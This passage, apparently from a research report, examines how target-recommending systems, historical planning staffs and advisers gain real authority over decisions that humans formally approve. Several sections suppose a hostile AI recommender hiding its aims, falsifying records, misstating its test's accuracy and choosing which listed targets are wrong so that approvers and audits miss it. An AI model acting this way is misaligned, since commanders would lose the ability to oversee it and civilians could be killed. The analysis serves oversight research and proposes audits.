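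Burke had an interest in the matter because the Navy was competing with Strategic Air Command for money and missions, but later evidence supports his prediction. Admiral Roy Johnson, deputy director of the Omaha staff from 1961 to 1963, recalled that overkill had built up Strategic Air Command's prestige and created a need for more forces and a larger budget. In the 1980s its commander, General John Chain, told Congress that he needed 10,000 weapons because he had 10,000 targets. In an interview with Stover (2020), *Trump’s nuclear insecurities and other secrets from the author of “The Bomb”*, the journalist Fred Kaplan called this logic circular, since the planners also assigned whatever weapons they had to targets. A larger arsenal therefore led to a longer list, which helped to justify the arsenal. The list alone did not cause the arms race, but the people who compiled it supplied one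 of the arguments for more weapons.

### What presidents could order

Presidents and their advisers set the plan's broad aims, but several disliked the plan the staff produced. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *SIOP 62 Brief* (1961) records that Eisenhower approved the concept behind the target system in February 1960. He later reportedly said that the finished plan frightened the devil out of him. The plan had 16 options, but they differed mainly in how much time forces had to prepare before launch.

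John F. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed for alternatives to attacks on cities. The revised plan of August 1962 had five main options, but the staff had still assigned about 80 weapons to the Moscow area. The main options were still the same when Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger first saw the plan in January 1969. Burr (2005) reports in *To Have the Only Option That of Killing 80 Million People* that the smallest option in 1971 would have used about 3,200 bombs and warheads. A president could exclude some countries or command centres, but had no plan for a strike with a few weapons.

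Kissinger thought that no adversary would believe a threat on that scale, and he asked for smaller options. In March 1970 he flew to Omaha for a briefing. General Bruce Holloway, who then ran both the command and the target staff, reported that it had gone well and that his officers had deliberately not discussed some aspects of the plan. Nixon did not sign an order for limited options until January 1974, and according to Burr the military took until the late 1970s and early 1980s to make them available.

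Kaplan says that when Frank Miller, a civilian official at the Pentagon, examined the plan in the 1980s, its smallest "limited" option launched 900 missiles. An intelligence analyst told Miller that Soviet radar would show 200 or more missiles as a single mass. A president who chose the plan's smallest option could therefore have ordered what looked from Moscow like an all-out attack. By preparing the choices, the planners influenced a decision that formally belonged to the president alone.

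They were not the only obstacle. A Pentagon study done for Kissinger found that US command centres could not both survive an attack and direct a limited nuclear war. The Joint Chiefs defended the existing plan, and Nixon showed little enthusiasm in 1970 for ordering a study of it. *Principals with Agency* (2022) gives a wider reason for caution about blaming secrecy. It argues that US civilians often defer to military advice even when they have their own information and analysis, so deference is partly a choice. For nuclear targets, both secrecy and deference seem to apply. Kissinger asked and did not get the whole answer, but the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) also notes that civilians did not scrutinise the Omaha staff from the 1960s to the 1980s. Leaders who choose to defer can stop, but only if they realise how much they are deferring.

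### What the reviews found

Between 1989 and 1991 Miller led a small team of Pentagon civilians in reviewing each target on the list and the number of weapons the staff had aimed at it. According to Kaplan, they found about 700 weapons aimed at Moscow, nearly nine times the number in the early 1960s. Another 17 were aimed at an Arctic airbase that was too cold to use for three-quarters of the year. A missile defence site at Moscow had 69 aimed at it, although it emerged after the Cold War that the site could not have shot anything down.

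Part of the excess came from dividing up the work. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Bomb*, a review of Kaplan's book, describes a factory, a railway yard and the defence ministry in Moscow that all lay within range of one weapon, though planners had given separate instructions for destroying each. Each instruction made sense by itself, so someone checking one target at a time would have found nothing wrong. Miller's team found the waste because it could compare entries across the whole list.

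The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Scratches Nuclear Targets in Soviet Bloc* reported in April 1991 that the review had removed well over 1,000 targets, and perhaps more than 2,000, from a total of about 8,500. About 1,000 were in eastern Europe, whose governments were no longer enemies. Others, such as reserve airstrips and unmanned command posts, had been dubious from the start. The review also relaxed rules that assigned four or more weapons to some targets.

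General Lee Butler took over Strategic Air Command in January 1991. In *General Lee Butler Reflects on Working Toward Peace*, he says he had never before had access to the entire plan, although he had been responsible for the policy behind it in an earlier post in Washington. He found 12,500 targets and spent three years examining every one, at about 11 a day. He also learned that planners measured the effect of an attack by blast alone and left out fire and radiation. By the time he retired in 1994, the list was down to 3,000.

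Butler's starting figure is much higher than the newspaper's, which covered only the Soviet bloc. Both figures are hard to check because the plans remain secret, and the National Security Archive has cautioned that secrecy also hides whether his reforms lasted. In both accounts, though, experienced officials who saw the whole list found much on it that they could not justify.

The planners kept their influence after the cuts. Strategic Command, which replaced Strategic Air Command in 1992, studied how many nuclear weapons the country needed. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001) says that the command used its expertise in war planning to contain ambitions for disarmament during the 1994 review of nuclear policy. Very few people in the White House or Congress had ever read the war plan. This is the closest case in the historical record to the stepwise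 argument, because the planners' skill at compiling the plan gave them a say in the political question of how much the government should disarm.

### The sceptic's reply

A sceptic can accept all of this and point out that the planners never took over anything. Gates's order withheld command authority at the start, and in 30 years of compiling the US nuclear target list they never gained the authority to launch. When the Cold War ended, a few civilians and a reforming general removed thousands of targets, and the government carried on as before. The Omaha staff had influence, but they remained far from decisive control.

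However, the general who directed the target list also commanded nuclear bombers and missiles, and Eisenhower had given him and several other commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in an emergency. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) explains that the permission applied only if there was a major attack on US territory or forces and no time or means to reach the president. It lapsed as soon as someone could reach the president or a successor. This case shows that a government may give one person both powers when it values speed. It doesn't show that compiling a list leads to launch authority, because Eisenhower had begun this delegation in the 1950s, before the target staff existed, and he gave it to the general as a commander.

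The slow correction of the list weakens the sceptic's point about civilian control. Burke and Kistiakowsky identified the main problems within months of the list's creation, but the deep cuts came about 30 years later. By then the Soviet bloc was collapsing, the defence budget was falling and an arms treaty was close. Senior officers had also asked for the review. An error that lasts 30 years is reversible only in a limited sense, although the country never had to carry out the plan.

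The planners also differed from an AI in ways that could make an AI less or more dangerous than they were. Strategic Air Command had bombers, a budget and allies in Congress, which a recommendation system lacks, so the case may exaggerate what expertise could achieve alone. But the planners faced rivals in the Navy who understood nuclear targeting and objected from the start. They also wanted the United States to survive a war, and Miller could find their excesses in their own records. A hostile AI would have a reason to falsify those records, or to make sure each entry looked sound to anyone checking it.

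## How much a recommender decides when a human must approve

The planners in Omaha could not order a nuclear strike, but they decided much of what a president could order. An AI that recommends targets is in a similar position, because a human must still approve each strike. How much that person decides depends on what they know, what alternatives they can see and how long they have to think. Economists have modelled what happens when an adviser knows more than the person in charge, and psychologists have tested how often people defer to a machine that contradicts them.

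### When the adviser knows more

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from a 1997 article by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. In their model, a superior and a subordinate must choose one of several projects or do nothing. Some projects would be disastrous, so neither would pick one blindly. Both try to find out what each project would bring, and either may fail. If the superior learns enough, they pick the project they prefer. If only the subordinate learns enough, the subordinate proposes a favourite, and the superior agrees as long as their interests overlap enough to make it better for the superior, on average, than doing nothing. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior keeps formal authority.

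If *S* is the chance that the superior learns enough and *R* is the chance that the subordinate does, the subordinate makes the real decision in (1 − *S*) × *R* of cases. Suppose a targeting system has good information on 90% of the entries on a list, and a commander has time to examine 60% of the list independently. The system effectively decides 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, of the entries. If the list becomes six times longer but the commander has no more time, they can examine only 10% of it, and the system's share rises to 81% without anyone changing a rule or formally giving up power.

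Aghion and Tirole argue that subordinates gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded or decisions are urgent. They also gain it when they have several superiors, because each superior has less reason to investigate if another might do it. Layers of approval therefore offer less protection than they seem to. A military lawyer, a validation board and a commander could each assume that another had examined the evidence closely.

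A superior can benefit from giving up real authority. In the model, subordinates with more of it work harder to gather information, and the superior may gain more from that information than they lose in control. A commander could therefore sensibly give real authority to an honest system. But the model assumes that the superior knows how far their interests overlap with the subordinate's. A commander would not know this if a misaligned system hid its aims, and would keep approving its proposals in the false belief that their interests overlapped. The system would still have to make proposals that looked good, and it would have less influence over a commander who already knew of some safe and useful options, such as depots that analysts had studied before the war.

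### What the approver never sees

The political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal described another source of influence in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, an official proposes a level of public spending, and voters either accept it or get a fallback level. They accept any proposal they prefer to the fallback. An official who wants high spending can therefore get more than the voters would have chosen themselves, and the worse the fallback is for them, the more the official can get.

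Suppose a commander would ideally send 20% of strikes against the enemy's capital, and dislikes going over that figure as much as going under it. If the commander rejects the proposed target list, the force has to use an older plan that sends only 5% there. That plan is 15 points below the ideal, so the commander would accept a list that sends up to 35%, which is 15 points above the ideal. If the staff had kept an alternative plan with 17%, the commander would accept at most 23%. In general, for an ideal *v* and a fallback *r* below it, the limit is 2*v* − *r*. The power a system gains from proposing the list therefore depends partly on whether anyone else has prepared a decent alternative.

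The voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model cannot amend the proposal, but US doctrine allows a commander to amend the draft list and so move it back towards the commander's own ideal. To do that, the commander needs some idea of what could replace the entries on the list. If the same system found and ranked the candidates, the commander may not know about a better target.

Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University write in *Losing the Loop* (2026) that in intelligence and surveillance work, options selected by machines have already narrowed the choices people perceive before any human review begins. They give no figures for this. They place AI that ranks options at the second of five levels of autonomy, where a human still has primary authority but the system's framing of the options has begun to influence that person's thinking. Their remedies include mandatory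 human checkpoints, outputs that people can inspect and decision logs that auditors can read. For target lists, such a log would be most useful if it also recorded the candidates the system left out.

### Evidence that the adviser designs

An approver who cannot visit a site must rely on evidence about it, and the adviser may control how that evidence is produced. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) calculates how much a sender who chooses the test can influence a receiver who understands the test and reasons correctly. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to run before a judge rules on a defendant, and the same calculation applies to an adviser who recommends targets to an approver.

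Suppose a system finds 1,000 candidate sites, of which 300 are valid targets, and an approver consents to a strike when at least 50% confident that the site is valid. Without further evidence, the approver would give each site a 30% chance of being valid and reject them all. With a perfect test, the approver would approve the 300 valid sites.

The sender can get more strikes approved by using a less accurate test. It marks all 300 valid sites for a strike, along with 300 of the 700 invalid ones. Half of the 600 marked sites are valid, so the approver is 50% confident in each. Correctly applying their own standard, the approver approves all 600 strikes, including the 300 on invalid sites.

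No test can do better than this against such an approver. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are valid, *t* the approver's threshold and *A* the share approved. At least a fraction *t* of the approved sites must be valid, since otherwise the approver would have refused. The valid sites among those approved therefore make up at least *t* × *A* of all candidates. But only *p* of the candidates are valid in the first place, so *t* × *A* cannot exceed *p*, and

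*A* ≤ *p* / *t*.

If *p* is 30%, the ceiling is 60% when the threshold *t* is 50% and about 33% when *t* is 90%. If *p* is at least *t*, the approver would consent to every site without a test.

| Approver's threshold | Most sites a sender can get approved, out of 1,000 | Invalid sites among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 | 300 |
| 75% | 400 | 100 |
| 90% | 333 | 33 |
| 100% | 300 | 0 |

A stricter standard of proof is thus a strong defence against false targets, but this result depends on demanding assumptions. The approver must know what share of the candidates is valid and how often the test marks an invalid one, have no other information, and draw the correct conclusion from each result. The sender must fix the test in advance, report whatever it shows, and want only to get as many sites approved as possible.

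A hostile system could falsely describe its test as 95% accurate and then mark any sites it chose. An approver who believed this would approve every marked site, at least until bad results came back. The system could also mislead the approver about the pool of candidates. An approver with a 50% threshold who wrongly thought that 60% of the candidates were valid would approve all 1,000 without any test. The ceiling protects only an approver who understands where the evidence comes from.

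### Choosing among valid targets

Even an approver who meets every assumption only checks whether each target is valid. Suppose an armed force has 3,000 valid targets but only enough aircraft and missiles to strike 1,000. All 3,000 pass this check, even at a threshold of 100%, so the recommender's ranking determines which 1,000 the force will strike.

Suppose 1,000 of these targets are near the front, 1,000 belong to the enemy's air defences and 1,000 are in or around the capital. The system could fill the whole list with valid targets from any one of these groups. It would only have to overstate how much striking that group would help, which is harder to disprove than a claim about what a building is.

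If the commander's guidance calls for 500 strikes near the front, 300 on air defences and 200 around the capital, the system cannot change those proportions without someone noticing. But if there are 1,000 possible targets around the capital, the system still chooses which 200 to recommend, and they could be mostly barracks or mostly ministries. Commanders could specify that mix too, but they would need time and would have to know what kinds of target are available.

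The system's influence also depends on there being more valid targets than available strikes. If there were 1,000 of each, the ranking would decide only the order in which targets were hit. AI tools that find more valid targets than a force can hit make the ranking more important, even if every target they find is genuine. The sceptic's point about substitution is a good answer only if the targets are close substitutes, and they aren't if striking ministries would lead to a different war from striking barracks.

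### How often people give in to a machine

The economic models mostly assume that approvers reason well. Real approvers may rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies (automation bias) or ignore a machine they have good reason to trust (algorithm aversion). *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that in 1988 the combat system on the US warship *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew overrode the system and shot the airliner down.

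*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most worrying results for human approval. In two experiments, people had to tell enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation and then decide whether to kill. After each identification, a robot or an on-screen agent gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identifications and their decisions to kill in most cases. According to the University of California, Merced, where the lead author works, about two-thirds of participants changed their minds, and accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The robot's physical presence made no difference in the first experiment, and in the second, people trusted the most humanlike agent only slightly more than the least humanlike one.

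The task made people unusually easy to sway because they had seen the images only briefly and could not look again before deciding. Approvers are in a similar position if the system supplies all their evidence, but not if they can call up other images or ask another analyst. Random advice is less dangerous than advice from a hostile system, which could choose when to disagree.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants practised telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones and then identified ten more under time pressure. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from a human analyst or an AI, and could then change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

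Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. That average includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so it understates how often they switched when the adviser disagreed. Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI would switch 20% of the time after its advice, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people overconfident in AI. If that also holds for officers, a short introductory course might leave them more easily swayed by AI than no course would.

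Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier sample. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the shape of the aircraft's wings and tail. Across all these rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

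This is encouraging for human approval, and it is better evidence about soldiers than an experiment on civilians. But it rests on just 20 cases of a cadet following wrong advice. The public also took the test three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools, so training may not explain the whole gap. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the tests are good, but it would also make them more likely to follow a system that behaved well in testing and badly in war.

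The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, but these figures probably overstate algorithm aversion. The number of rounds behind them roughly matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so they appear to count participants as rejecting advice even when they kept an answer the AI had agreed with.

Two features of the experiment's design matter more for target lists. Participants gave their own answer before they heard any advice, whereas an officer reading a ranked list usually sees the recommendation first. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because a system has not alerted them. A commander who never hears of a better target makes this kind of error, and low automation bias toward the listed targets would not prevent it.

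Surveys suggest that officers are cautious about AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 what affected their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Kahn and colleagues summarise his research as showing that military people trust AI in theory but hold conservative views on how to use and oversee it. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical advice in military decisions, found that no participant with a robot adviser reported following it blindly. Several doubted that a computer could understand morality, and those who took its advice gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

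These answers are weaker evidence than the aircraft experiments because people may not notice what has influenced them. A participant could adopt the robot's suggestion and sincerely give a different reason for the choice. People also seem warier of a machine's moral advice than of its claim that a building holds missiles. A hostile targeting system would have little reason to argue about ethics if it could justify the strike with factual claims.

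None of these experiments covers months of use. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that operators of useful AI agents check them less critically over time and unintentionally hand over authority, which a 12-minute test would not reveal.

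### Lavender and the Gospel

The best-known claims about careless approval concern Israel's war in Gaza after October 2023. Israel used a system called the Gospel to suggest buildings as targets and another, Lavender, to mark people as suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* that, according to six Israeli intelligence officers, Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians at its peak.

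According to the officers, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of these people early in the war and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. The army then allowed much wider use of its lists. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

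Such a check could catch a woman the system marked by mistake, but not a man with the wrong name or job. The officers knew roughly how many entries were wrong without knowing which. The approver learned almost nothing independently, and so lacked what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over the individual entry.

The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it did not use an AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the legal definition. Part of the disagreement may be between official rules and what officers did under pressure, but the two sides also describe the system itself differently.

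Later commentary has not settled the matter. Responsible Statecraft has repeated the claim that approval shrank to a few seconds of rubber-stamping, but it cites *+972*, so it adds no independent evidence. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they say Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. Nadibaidze and colleagues, who reviewed the reporting on both systems, warn that outsiders can seldom tell exactly what role such a system played in a particular attack.

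If commanders did choose the level of confidence, they had more control than the phrase "rubber stamp" suggests. A commander who accepts 90% accuracy is deciding about thousands of people at once, and the junior officer who then approves a name has little left to decide. This arrangement keeps real authority with humans as long as the 90% figure is true and the errors are random. A hostile system could keep the same error rate but choose who was wrongly listed. On a list of 37,000 names, it could place about 3,700 people of its choosing, and a sample that measured only the error rate would not detect this.

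### A thousand targets a day

US forces reportedly struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. If one commander with a few advisers had reviewed them all one after another, without breaks, they would have had about 86 seconds for each. That is about four times as long as the Israeli officer described, but hardly enough to read a summary and look at an image.

A high volume of targets does not by itself prove that human approval is a formality, because armed forces can divide the work. Ten cells would have had more than 14 minutes for each target, and 42 could have spent an hour on each. Analysts also examine many targets before a war begins, so the final approver may only need to confirm that nothing has changed.

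Adding cells solves only part of the problem. With 42 cells, each would see about 24 targets a day, or 2.4% of the total. A cell's members could check those entries carefully without noticing that a disproportionate share of the full list was in the capital. As with the US nuclear plan, someone has to compare entries across the full list, and this gets harder as the number of cells grows.

Staff numbers also matter. The XVIII Airborne Corps used 20 people to match the work of an Iraq War targeting cell that had more than 2,000, according to Kahn and colleagues. If each team handled 1,000 targets a day, with everyone working an eight-hour shift, the larger team would have 16 hours of human work for each target and the smaller less than ten minutes. Neither team necessarily worked at that rate, and software now does much of what the 2,000 people did. But many of those people would have handled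 the evidence, and any of them might have noticed something wrong.

Speed may also come from cutting out clerical work. In testimony to Congress in May, Stanley (2026) said that the Maven team had built tools to "amplify human judgment" and that Maven had reduced the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East. If the software saves an hour of copying data between systems, commanders can give that hour to the people who check targets or use it to strike more targets. Striking more targets increases the recommender's real authority, and commanders in a war are under strong pressure to do so.

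### What Congress heard in September

At a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, witnesses said human approval might not be enough to guarantee control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing was held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House of Representatives body that can hold hearings but cannot advance legislation. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

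In June, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to keep the speed and scale of military AI within the "cognitive capacities of users" and to make sure that life-and-death decisions do not become automatic in practice. This is close to what Aghion and Tirole's model implies, since it would protect the approver's time and attention as well as the requirement for their signature.

The testimony is informed opinion more than measurement. None of the five witnesses represented the Pentagon, and they were discussing human rights, not the possibility that a system might have aims of its own. Their warning is consistent with the arithmetic of 1,000 targets a day and with the experiments by Holbrook and colleagues. It is less consistent with the West Point results, because those cadets usually resisted bad advice when they could check it.

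David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned attacks for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction was instead between AI that supports the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and AI that controls it. In his view, what matters is whether commanders keep appropriate human judgement over the use of force. But a system can move from support to control without any change in its formal role, when approvers no longer have the time, independent evidence or alternatives they would need to refuse its recommendations.

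Outsiders cannot yet tell how close the US armed forces are to that point. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) suggested what to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians. It would help to know what share of recommendations approvers reject, although a low share could mean either that the system is good or that nobody is checking. Commanders could tell the difference by planting a few false targets in an exercise and counting how many were approved. To test the ranking as well, they would have to remove some of the best targets from the list and see whether anyone asked about them.

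## Whether many target choices add up to a different campaign

In the later years of the Vietnam War, a mainframe computer graded the security of South Vietnam's hamlets, and air planners used the grades to help decide where to bomb. The grades depended partly on rounding, so two almost identical hamlets could receive different grades. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) uses these differences to measure what happened when the algorithm's output led planners to bomb one such hamlet more than the other. The results test the sceptic's premise that single target choices have no lasting effect.

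### A grade for every hamlet

US district advisers and their staff collected answers to 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy. The computer sorted most of these questions into 19 groups. For each group, it started with equal odds that the hamlet belonged to any of five classes, from A (very secure) to E (very insecure). It then revised the odds after each answer using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. An A was worth five points, a B four, and so on down to one for an E, so the score for each group was

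*s* = 5·P(A) + 4·P(B) + 3·P(C) + 2·P(D) + 1·P(E).

The computer rounded each score to the nearest whole number and combined the 19 results, two or three at a time, into one grade. When it combined two, it took their average and rounded down. In a simplified case with only two scores, a hamlet with 4.7 and 4.50 would get two fives and an A, while one with 4.7 and 4.49 would get a five and a four, and so a B. Planners saw only the final grade for each hamlet.

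Some of the inputs were arbitrary too. For one group of questions, the designers asked officers in the field how likely hamlets of each class were to produce each answer. The officers disagreed widely, so the designers threw out the most extreme replies and averaged the rest.

Hamlets just below a threshold closely resembled those just above it, and nobody could have deliberately moved a hamlet across the threshold because nobody saw the unrounded scores. In 1969 the computer calculated grades but nobody distributed them, and falling below a threshold made no difference to later bombing. Once planners began to receive the grades, falling just below a threshold raised the share of months in the next quarter with air or artillery strikes near people's homes by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of about 28%. Dell and Querubin attribute this mainly to aircraft, because the grades had no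 immediate effect on where ground troops went.

The effect of the choice persisted even as new grades replaced the old one, and the gap averaged 4.4 points over the whole period until the US withdrawal. Bombing made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its next grade and led to more bombing.

Dell and Querubin then estimated what happened when a hamlet went from no strikes to the average level, which was strikes in about a quarter of months.

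| Outcome | Average in the sample | Estimated effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong guerrilla squad active in the village | 38% | +27 points |
| Viet Cong political branch active | 25% | +25 points |
| Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians in a given month | 16% | +9 points |
| All posts on the village committee filled | 84% | −21 points |
| Local government regularly collects taxes | 70% | −25 points |
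| Access to primary school | 88% | −16 points |
| Households active in civic organisations | 29% | −13 points |

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. The standard error of the effect on guerrilla squads implies a range from about 5 to 49 points. Public opinion surveys and the armed forces' own records showed similar patterns, so it's unlikely the advisers had just reported what suited them. The effects on security in the year after the US withdrawal were statistically indistinguishable from the earlier ones, which suggests the harm outlasted the American bombing.

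This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring how an algorithm's output altered a war. Commanders kept formal authority and considered the grade alongside enemy movements, the safety of friendly troops and their goals for the region. The grade changed some of their decisions, mostly where they knew little else about a hamlet. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to real-time intelligence. Before 1968, planners answered a detailed set of questions before allocating each flight, but they shortened this process as the air war grew. Dell and Querubin think their estimates apply best when a force speeds up its air strikes without expanding its intelligence to match.

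However, rounding raised some hamlets' grades and lowered others' more or less at random. The study therefore shows that small differences changed what happened in particular hamlets, but it doesn't show that they changed the outcome of the war. It found little sign that bombing one village affected its neighbours. The estimates don't reflect places where planners had detailed intelligence on an important target, because planners would have bombed those places anyway. A hostile system could have done more than rounding did by pushing many hamlets' grades the same way. If the programmers had rounded every score down instead of to the nearest whole number, about half of the scores would have fallen by a point, assuming an even spread.

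The same study supports the sceptic's view that people's broader choices matter. The US Marines, who commanded the northernmost military region, put small units into villages and built schools and clinics, while the Army, in the neighbouring region, relied on heavy firepower. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets within 25 kilometres of the boundary and found that the Viet Cong attacked those on the Marines' side much less often. Other differences between the two services may explain part of the gap. But if the strategy mattered as much as it seems to, a commander could change a campaign more by choosing a different approach than by correcting individual grades.

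### Oil or railways

Walt Rostow, one of President Johnson's national security advisers, expected firepower to convince Vietnamese peasants that the government would win. He had begun his career as an economist in London, choosing bombing targets. A dispute he joined there shows how far expert advisers can change a campaign when they agree with the commander on its aim.

The US air forces had committed to precision bombing without a staff able to work out which parts of the German economy to bomb, so they turned to civilians (*Beginnings of Air Targeting*). The official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, traces the 1943 plan for bombing Germany largely to a report by a committee of analysts. In London, the Enemy Objectives Unit did this work. Fifteen professionals, mostly economists, served in it at various times from September 1942. They began with about 285 reports on the weakest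 points of particular German plants (Rostow 1992, *The Enemy Objective Unit*).

They then developed a rule for comparing whole systems of targets. They looked for the system in which destroying the fewest targets would have the largest, quickest and longest-lasting effect on the battlefield. For each system, they asked how far Germany could limit the effect by diverting civilian output to the army, or by drawing on stocks while it repaired the damage.

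By early March 1944, the unit was recommending attacks on oil targets. General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the US strategic bombers in Europe, agreed. Eisenhower's deputy, Arthur Tedder, preferred to bomb marshalling yards, where railways sort wagons into trains. Tedder's adviser, the zoologist Solly Zuckerman, later wrote in The New York Review of Books that the railway plan had two aims: to hinder the movement of German troops and supplies, and to help halt German industry. Spaatz replied that the Germans could repair the few essential lines overnight.

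At a meeting on 25 March, Eisenhower chose to bomb the railways because this would give some immediate help to the landings in Normandy, while bombing oil might take effect too late. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The War on the Rails* says that the choice meant accepting up to 160,000 French casualties. Six days later Spaatz wrote to Eisenhower again. In the letter, which the Eisenhower Foundation has published, Spaatz accepted that the earlier raids on French railways had been necessary, but questioned whether more of them would achieve as much as attacks on oil.

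The losing side then used the target list to get around the decision. Eisenhower's headquarters had restricted the air forces in the Mediterranean to marshalling yards. Its standard list of yards included Ploesti, in Romania, because each oil refinery there had small yards outside it. On 5 April American bombers attacked Ploesti and in effect bombed the refineries. The orders allowed the target, but hitting it served the strategy that Eisenhower had just postponed. Rostow calls the attack both insubordinate and successful.

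Spaatz also threatened to resign, and Eisenhower let him use two days of good weather before the landings to attack oil targets. On 12 May Spaatz's bombers struck several plants in central Germany. Intercepted German messages convinced Tedder, because they showed that Germany had made defending oil its top priority, above even its fighter factories. By Rostow's figures, German production of aircraft fuel fell from 180,000 tonnes in March to 10,000 in September.

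The effect of bombing on Germany's fighter force depended on which system the bombers hit. Production rose from 381 single-engined fighters in January 1943 to 1,050 in July. American attacks on the factories then forced Germany to disperse the work, and by December production had fallen to 560. Production in the dispersed factories rose again later in 1944, but Germany had too little fuel to train the pilots or fly the aircraft.

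Rostow was on one side of the dispute, and the postwar surveys gave his opponents more credit than he does. The US Strategic Bombing Survey described the collapse in fuel output but called the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy. A British survey, which Zuckerman helped lead, also favoured transport. The bombers eventually hit both fuel and transport heavily, so the effects are hard to separate.

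On either view, the choice between two lists that served the same aim made a real difference to the campaign. But senior commanders argued over it openly for weeks, and the economists needed the support of Spaatz and his bombers to get their way. Rostow warns against exaggerating the unit's role. An AI that wanted to replace one target system with another would need commanders willing to argue for its advice, or a list loose enough to admit targets from the other system, as happened with Ploesti.

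### Killing leaders

The claim that one target seldom matters is weakest for heads of state. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) studied assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004. Countries with assassination attempts differ from those without, so they compared successful attempts with failed ones. Whether a bullet hits is partly luck, much like the rounding in Vietnam. They found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy in the year after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. They also found effects on the intensity of small conflicts.

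A 13-point difference is large for a single death, but it would be a poor basis for a plan. It is an average over many countries, and democracy might well not follow any particular killing ordered to bring it about.

Johnston (2012), in *Does Decapitation Work?*, applied the same method to insurgent groups. In one of his examples of luck, Russian agents hid explosives in a car due to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, but Dudayev's itinerary changed and he travelled with another driver. Johnston found that in years when governments killed or captured an insurgency's leader, they were 32 percentage points more likely to defeat the insurgency than in years when they tried and failed, and the campaign was 27 points more likely to end.

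Most attempts to remove a leader fail, though. Johnston counted 118 attempts in 90 campaigns, of which 46, or 39%, succeeded, according to the Belfer Center's summary of his work. If failed attempts had no effect, a recommendation to target a leader would raise the chance of victory that year by about 12 percentage points (0.39 × 32). Johnston notes that failures might do harm, for example by angering the population. In that case, part of the 32-point gap would come from that harm, and the benefit of trying would be smaller.

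The political scientist Jenna Jordan disputes how far Johnston's result applies. In *Article Review 15*, Jordan (2012) points out that he counted only the top leader of each group, whose loss may matter most, and that his data end in 2003. Many later killings did not destroy or seriously weaken the group. She also objects that he does not explain when removing leaders works. Her own research and a separate study by Bryan Price both found that killing or capturing leaders has little effect on groups more than 20 years old. In *Attacking the Leader, Missing the Mark*, Jordan argues that older and larger groups develop a bureaucracy with clear rules of succession, and that support from the surrounding community helps a group survive.

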